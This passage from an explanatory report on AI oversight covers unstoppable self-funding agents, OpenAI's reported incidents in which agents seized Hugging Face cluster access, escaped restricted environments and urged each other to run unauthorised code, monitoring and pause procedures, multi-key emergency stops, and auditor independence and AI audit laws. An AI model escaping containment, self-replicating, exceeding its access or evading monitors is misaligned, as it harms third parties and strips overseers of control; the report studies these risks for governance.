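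Allen and colleagues explain that the case against the developers depends on their having kept the service running, rather than on having written its contracts. They ask who the operator would be if an AI agent paid for, launched and ran such a service itself. Even with human defendants, the second trial will start more than four years after the sanctions, which is far too slow to stop an agent.

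### Agents that nobody can shut down

Spore.fun combines AI agents with the features that made Tornado Cash hard to stop. Its agents run downloadable models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Phala Network, a decentralised computing market. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token and pays for its own computing. When the total value of its token passes a threshold, the agent creates offspring with random changes to traits such as how often they post online. Hu and Rong report five generations of offspring, and write that the people who launched the first agents can't inspect them, seize their money or switch them off.

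This account relies on Hu and Rong's own earlier study and may overstate the agents' independence. The agents need people to keep buying their tokens and physical chips, which their owners could unplug. Hu and Rong also count the makers of trusted execution environments (TEEs) among the parties that still have some control over such systems.

Allen and colleagues call agents that can't be shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its test environment and copy itself. The survey cites experiments in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In tests of spreading to other machines, models completed many of the steps but not the whole sequence, and had particular trouble with identity checks. Computing markets that don't require identity checks would remove that obstacle.

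Those tests also used older models than the ones in the July attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its agents gained administrator-level or similar access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Gaining control of a server is one of the harder steps toward running a copy of a large model on it.

Allen and colleagues point out that a bad reputation comes too late to restrain such agents, because the harm has already happened and blockchain payments are final. They propose building limits into the services that agents use, including caps on spending and on the rate of transactions, which would apply before anything went wrong. A circuit breaker would suspend an agent's permissions if it spent unusually fast or departed from its declared behaviour, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a panic.

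If each of 1,000 agents could spend at most $10 an hour, the whole group could lose no more than $10,000 in an hour. A contract can easily enforce that cap. Using a contract to determine whether an agent has departed from its declared behaviour would be harder, and may require the kind of judgement that Monday's investigators had to make. Spending caps also don't help against agents that don't need money, such as those that attacked Hugging Face using exposed credentials and software flaws. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such agents on a network where no single party can intervene.

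### Building rules into the protocol

Hu and Rong propose building limits into the systems that agents depend on. A speed limit works only if drivers understand and obey it, whereas a barrier between two lanes stops a car whatever its driver intends. In the same way, a blockchain could reject a forbidden transaction. Agents would not have to understand the rule, and nobody would have to find their owners or punish anyone afterwards.

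Two draft Ethereum standards are early examples of how decentralised economic mechanisms could enforce decisions about AI agents. ERC-8004 provides registries for agents' identities, reputations and test results. An unregistered agent can't build a reputation there or be found by customers. Under ERC-8183, a contract holds the payment for a job until an evaluator approves the work, so somebody still has to judge the work before the contract can act. An optional addition refuses funding when an agent's reputation is too low. Neither draft is in wide use, and both bind only the agents that take part.

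Somebody also has to write the rules. Hu and Rong accept that their approach gives power to chip makers, blockchain developers and certification bodies, which may be less accountable than the regulators they displace. They therefore set four ethical conditions:

- Legitimacy: the people who design the rules need some form of democratic authority, which token votes don't easily provide.
- Contestability: people must be able to challenge and change the rules, for instance through sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses after a set time.
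- Transparency: the designers must explain the values and compromises behind the rules in plain language, as well as publishing the code.
- Non-domination: nobody, including designers, rich token holders and those who run the computers, may use control of the system to exercise arbitrary power.

Hu and Rong acknowledge that no existing proposal fully meets these conditions, and that agents might avoid strict rules by moving to a more permissive blockchain. They think this problem is easier than tracking down anonymous owners, because relatively few organisations build the underlying systems. That is plausible for chips, which only a few companies can make, but less convincing for blockchains, since anyone can start a new one by copying the software.

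Letting people contest and change a rule also lets others bribe or threaten them to change it. Automatic enforcement is attractive mainly because it prevents this, but if nobody can change a rule, its mistakes are permanent. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) warns that nobody can remove a harmful contract from a blockchain, whether its creator made a mistake or meant to defraud people. The paper's example is an agent that sets up a pyramid scheme to increase its own holdings.

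Enforcement contracts could cause similar harm. Suppose the laboratory's contract takes another $100,000 for every hour that the gateway reports a breach, and a mistake in the gateway's address list makes it report breaches that aren't happening. A human official could suspend the fine after one phone call. If nobody could override the contract, it would take $2.4 million a day until the deposit ran out.

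### How quickly each can act

OpenAI's account of the July attack gives dates that make it possible to compare agents' speed with that of the procedures in earlier sections.

| Event or procedure | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents go from sharing Hugging Face credentials to controlling parts of several clusters | About 2 days |
| UMA's token holders vote on a disputed answer | 2 to 4 days |
| DAOs with a delay before voting wait for it to end | 1 to 7 days in eleven DAOs |
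| A dispute game runs for 40 rounds, with an hour for each reply | Up to 40 hours |
| GaleStorm's challenge window stays open | 15 to 60 minutes |
| OpenAI staff decide whether to pause flagged activity, under a target set after the attack | About 1 hour |

Most of the votes would have finished after the agents were inside. The agents made smaller decisions even faster. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

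A contract or an ordinary program could freeze an agent's permissions immediately, before any vote, and people could debate the freeze afterwards. This would need automation but not decentralisation, since the laboratory's own script could do it.

OpenAI's staff responded slowly mainly because they didn't recognise what was happening. Agents left the first message on the improvised board on 12 May. In late May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in July did not know how significant these findings were. A security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message and eight days after agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI started shutting down the tests that day. A token vote would have been delayed just as long, because token holders could not have voted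 on an incident that nobody had recognised.

In response, OpenAI expanded its automatic monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes small detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and refer suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. Pausing by default is sensible because staff who are unsure don't have to prove that something is wrong before they act, but the people deciding still work for the company that loses money from a pause.

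### OpenAI's pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused its own work several times after the Hugging Face attack. It first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it said that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that it had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold.

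OpenAI did not say in its announcements who gave the orders. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Sam Altman presented the August pause as the company's own step, in line with its commitment to intervene when capabilities outpace safety. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay the release. None of these accounts describes an order from a government or an outside evaluator. METR and Redwood Research could investigate and publish within limits, but the published terms gave them no power to halt a training run.

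The company also decided when to start again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, and mentions no outside approval. In September, an internal research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. About three weeks after the restart, OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months.

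That pause lasted 11 days. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and mistakes and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a narrower claim than that agents couldn't escape.

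NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that the company barred internet access for training its most advanced models. It also reports that METR and Redwood Research announced in late October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The public learned of them about three weeks after the restart, though the two organisations may have told OpenAI earlier.

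The pauses are evidence in favour of human discretion. OpenAI stopped profitable work without waiting for a vote or a court, and said the cost and delay to its research were great. Staff also reviewed each job separately and gave priority to moving safety research into the more secure environments, so that it could resume first. A contract that simply cut the power would have halted the safety research as well.

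The same discretion let OpenAI decide when it was safe to resume. Its August requirements may have been reasonable, but the September escape and the flaws found afterwards show they left gaps. An outside evaluator with power over the restart might have missed those gaps too, but it would have had less to lose by asking for another week of tests.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Axios notes that Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but weakened that commitment in February 2026. A smart contract could make such a promise harder to break by holding a large deposit that the company would lose if it did. This may be the best use of irreversible code in enforcement, because the company would be binding itself. Someone would still have to judge whether the company could control its models, and the deposit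 would have to be worth more than the training run.

### Emergency powers

Anyone who can stop a dangerous system can also stop a safe one, whether by mistake, under pressure or to help a competitor. Removing this power prevents its misuse but leaves nobody able to act in an emergency. Requiring more signatures makes misuse less likely but increases the risk that nobody can act in time.

Suppose seven outside organisations hold keys to the laboratory's controller. The results below assume that, at any given moment, each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt or, in a separate calculation, a 10% chance of being unreachable.

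| Signatures needed to stop the tests | Chance that corrupt keyholders could force a stop | Chance that too few keyholders are reachable in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 15% | Less than 0.001% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.02% | 2.6% |

Neither rule is adequate alone if one kind of error would be a disaster and the other very expensive. A better arrangement might let two keyholders order a short stop but require five to extend it. Corrupt keyholders could then interrupt the laboratory's work fairly easily but would struggle to shut it down for good. At $1 billion a month, a wrongful 72-hour stop would cost about $100 million, a serious but recoverable loss.

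The time limit has to fit the investigation. Covering OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have taken a 72-hour order and three extensions. If the tests restarted automatically when an order expired, a laboratory could answer questions slowly until the deadline passed. If they stayed off until somebody approved a restart, the keyholders could shut the laboratory down by doing nothing. One compromise is to keep the tests off only while the laboratory is withholding evidence the investigators need, but then someone has to decide whether it is doing so.

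Time limits also fail if the keyholders can renew an order indefinitely, since repeated 72-hour stops can last a year. Each extension could require more signatures and published reasons that a court could review. Making keyholders pay for wrongful stops would discourage abuse, but honest keyholders might then hesitate to stop a system when they were only 60% sure it was dangerous.

Smart contracts could count the signatures and enforce the deadlines, and their public record would show who had voted for each stop. The contracts would be less useful for deciding whether an extension was justified. The keyholders would have no power over a company that runs its models on its own machines until a law or contract required the company to install their controller and leave it connected.

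## Dividing trust among several human institutions

An ordinary contract, enforceable in court, could give seven organisations the keys to stop the laboratory's tests, without the need for a blockchain. Much of the protection of decentralised mechanisms comes from forcing a wrongdoer to corrupt several parties instead of one, and those parties can just as well be universities, public agencies and audit firms.

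### Separate teams and separate keys

In the Monday case, an outside custodian could store the logs, two teams could investigate separately, and a panel could decide what to do. The gateway would send each new record to the custodian immediately. If an engineer then deleted a record at the laboratory, the custodian would still have a copy, whereas public witnesses would have only a hash.

The custodian might leak the logs, so the laboratory should encrypt them and not give the custodian the whole key. Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, splits a key among several organisations. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three organisations may open the logs. The laboratory picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each organisation one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two organisations can draw the line through their points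 to find the 7. A line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere, so one organisation alone learns nothing useful. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that removes even small hints about the key. If the rule is three of five, the laboratory uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. The organisations should test their shares on a sample file first, in case the laboratory has handed out wrong ones.

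Two investigating teams will also find more faults than one. If each overlooks a given fault 30% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and either can publish alone, the fault will stay hidden only 9% of the time. If both had to agree before publishing, it would stay hidden 51% of the time. Threshold approval is therefore a good rule for halting tests, where a wrong decision can do serious harm, but a bad one for reporting problems. Letting each team publish alone does produce more false alarms. If each team raises one in 5% of reviews, about 10% of reviews will produce at least one.

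### When several bodies fail together

Suppose a release needs approval from three of five bodies, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt. There are ten ways to pick three bodies from five, so the chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. The chance that at least three are corrupt, including the cases of four and five, is 0.86%, compared with 10% for a single body.

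This calculation treats the five risks as unrelated. If there is also a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a shared funder, corrupts all five institutions, the chance of capture rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or 5.8%.

The last column below assumes instead that the bodies are honest but that each has a 10% chance of being unavailable.

| Approvals needed | Captured, unrelated risks only | Captured, with the shared cause | Approval fails because too few bodies are available |
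|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 41% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 5.1% | 0.09% |

Requiring all five to approve makes independent capture very rare but hardly reduces the risk from the shared cause. Approval also fails 41% of the time, and because every body has a veto, a rival company would need to corrupt only one to block a release. Adding four more bodies helps little. Cutting the shared risk from 5% to 1% would help much more, lowering the overall risk of capture under a three-of-five rule to 1.8%. The shared risk is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because people often discover a common weakness only after it has caused a failure.

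The same reasoning applies to blockchains. Ethereum adds blocks continuously but makes them final in batches, once validators with two-thirds of the stake have voted for a batch. If 700 out of 1,000 validators with equal stakes run the same program, one bug could make them all vote to finalise a false block. If 400 rent machines from one hosting company, an outage there could stop blocks from becoming final for a time, although the network would keep adding new ones. If one firm owns 400, its managers could cause the same disruption on purpose. The number of validators is therefore a poor guide to security unless we also know who owns them, what software they run and where they run it. A regulator can ask named institutions for this information, but anonymous validators can hide the fact that they share an owner.

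Human overseers of AI share weaknesses too. The three Hugging Face investigators came from two organisations, but they all worked from files that OpenAI had extracted and read them with copies of one OpenAI model. An outside custodian of the records would have helped more than a third organisation, which might have interpreted the same files differently but would have been no better placed to notice a missing one.

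### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined inspectors with tamper-evident devices for decades. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Its inspectors visit plants, count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the operator's accounts. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what happens around it. If inspectors find a broken seal, they still have to find out why and usually measure the contents again.

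Member states fund the International Atomic Energy Agency, so nuclear plants don't hire or pay the people who inspect them. But a country can refuse particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the agency's most experienced ones.

The system is much better at tracking declared material than at finding secret sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the agency was checking the material Iraq had declared. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

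The agency also can't force a country to comply. In December 2002 North Korea removed seals, disabled cameras and expelled the inspectors. Tampering with the devices made it obvious at once that something was wrong, as intended. The agency could report this to the United Nations Security Council but could not stop North Korea, which tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

AI models are harder to track than plutonium. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so counting files won't reveal the theft. Large collections of AI chips are easier to count, and inspectors could seal and film them. But inspectors could still miss a second copy of a model running on computers the laboratory hadn't declared, as nuclear inspectors missed undeclared work in Iraq.

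### Auditors who need their client's business

Having several auditors achieves little if the company under inspection hires them all. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. When signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them rather than upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions.

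Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a body to oversee auditors and limited the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Companies still paid their own auditors, and the act did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the financial regulator had supported this.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a bigger change with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to arrange and pay for their own yearly audits. Auditors needed certification, could lose it for a false report, and couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants that reported a payment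 had paid an average of only about 24,000 (roughly $480). Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran through the audits of 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
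- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors tended to put their false readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

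The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants under the new one. This suggests that incentives caused the change, rather than more honest firms joining the new system. Average emissions from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants.

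Some false reporting continued under the new system. For particles, 39% of auditors' readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment didn't test whether companies would accept a levy to pay for it.

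### How far the result applies to AI

An AI evaluator that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did under the old arrangement. The experiment is good evidence that a different arrangement can make auditors more honest, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not hold in other industries, and AI differs in several important ways.

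Pollution is easier to check than an AI agent's intent. An engineer can return to a chimney, repeat the measurement and compare the two numbers. In the experiment, the repeat visit typically came ten days after the audit. A second AI team could repeat a test on the same model or read the same transcripts, but no instrument can measure whether an agent meant to deceive. A bonus for agreeing with the second team would also tempt the first to guess the second team's opinion, as jurors do in a token court. Paying for accuracy therefore makes sense for tests with a known answer, including planted errors, but not for judgements about intent.

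Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms took part, and there were not enough plants for all the firms that wanted work under the new system. But few organisations can investigate a leading AI company, and some of them have ties to one. If only four were qualified and two had conflicts of interest, the company could easily guess which one would investigate it. Random assignment would need a longer list, perhaps including security firms and university groups.

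Gujarat's regulator could act on an honest report. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their pollution the most. An honest report on an AI company might have less effect if no authority could act on it.

The expected gain may be smaller too. In Gujarat, auditors were inventing readings on a large scale. The known problems in AI reviews are narrower and include limited scope, redactions and evaluators' worries about being invited back. Having someone else pay the evaluator would reduce the pressure to please a client, but it wouldn't give the evaluator access to withheld files.

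### What the law requires of AI auditors

US lawmakers have started to set rules for AI auditors. The terms below come from the text of the California and federal measures, and from accounts of the Illinois law by two law firms, Wilson Sonsini and Latham & Watkins (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

| Measure | Status | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Access |
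|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with yearly audits from January 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with compulsory registration of auditors from January 2029 | Not specified, but the audited company may pay | No right of access, but reports must describe important gaps |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit |
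| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | The company | Whatever the company allows |

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. California and New York require them only to describe how they use outside assessors. In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules would exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client, but not one that hopes the client will hire it again next year.

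The auditor may also learn things that the state doesn't. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys an advanced model, plus five years. It must also publish a high-level summary within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

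AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to be audited. CIO Dive reports that California's governor signed it together with SB 813, which covers organisations that check whether AI systems comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work. A firm also can't assign someone to an audit if they held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from joining that company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so they could join soon after it ends.

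California's registry resembles Gujarat's old system, in which auditors could lose their certification but still depended on the plants for business. One useful addition is that an auditor's employees can report misconduct to the state, and the auditor may not punish them for it. This protection might expose invented results sooner, but it is less likely to reveal a series of slightly generous judgements.

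The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further. It would require large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the plans themselves are good enough and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. Officials could see the unredacted version on request.

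The bill would give verifiers a reason to be careful. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The licence would work somewhat like a stake, except that the verifier would risk its future business instead of a deposit. But the bill would also shield verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, removing one of the few penalties an auditor can face years after an audit.

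The department could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. If a verifier saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. The bill therefore provides the enforcement that current AI evaluators lack. But the developer would still choose its verifier from the licensed firms, which would compete for its business.

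The bill's prospects are uncertain. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new session starts in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may act faster.

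Until then, developers outside these state laws mostly make their own arrangements. The White House accord commits its signatories to independent outside auditors, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies still have considerable control over what the auditors see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns. It adds that Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. Nothing suggests that the partnership has influenced Accenture's work, but the firm has a valuable commercial relationship to protect, as Andersen did with Enron.

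### Paying auditors from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion). An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

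This fund is closer to the Gujarat reform than any of the measures above, but it would start as a voluntary scheme. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, to recruit the first members and provide the first money. A company that disliked its assessor could threaten to stop contributing. A levy set by law would remove that threat and would still rise with spending on AI.

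A common fund alone would not secure access for assessors. METR assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and that METR approved the final text. The summary covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly left out whether its behaviour followed its intended goals. An assessor paid from a common fund could face the same limits unless the law gave it a right to see the developer's files and publish its findings.

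A single fund could also compromise all the assessors at once. If AI companies dominated its board, they could keep strict assessors off the approved list, and five assessments would be little safer than one. The fund could reduce this risk by publishing its entry requirements and drawing assessors by lot from everyone who meets them. A separate body with its own budget could also repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the assessments.
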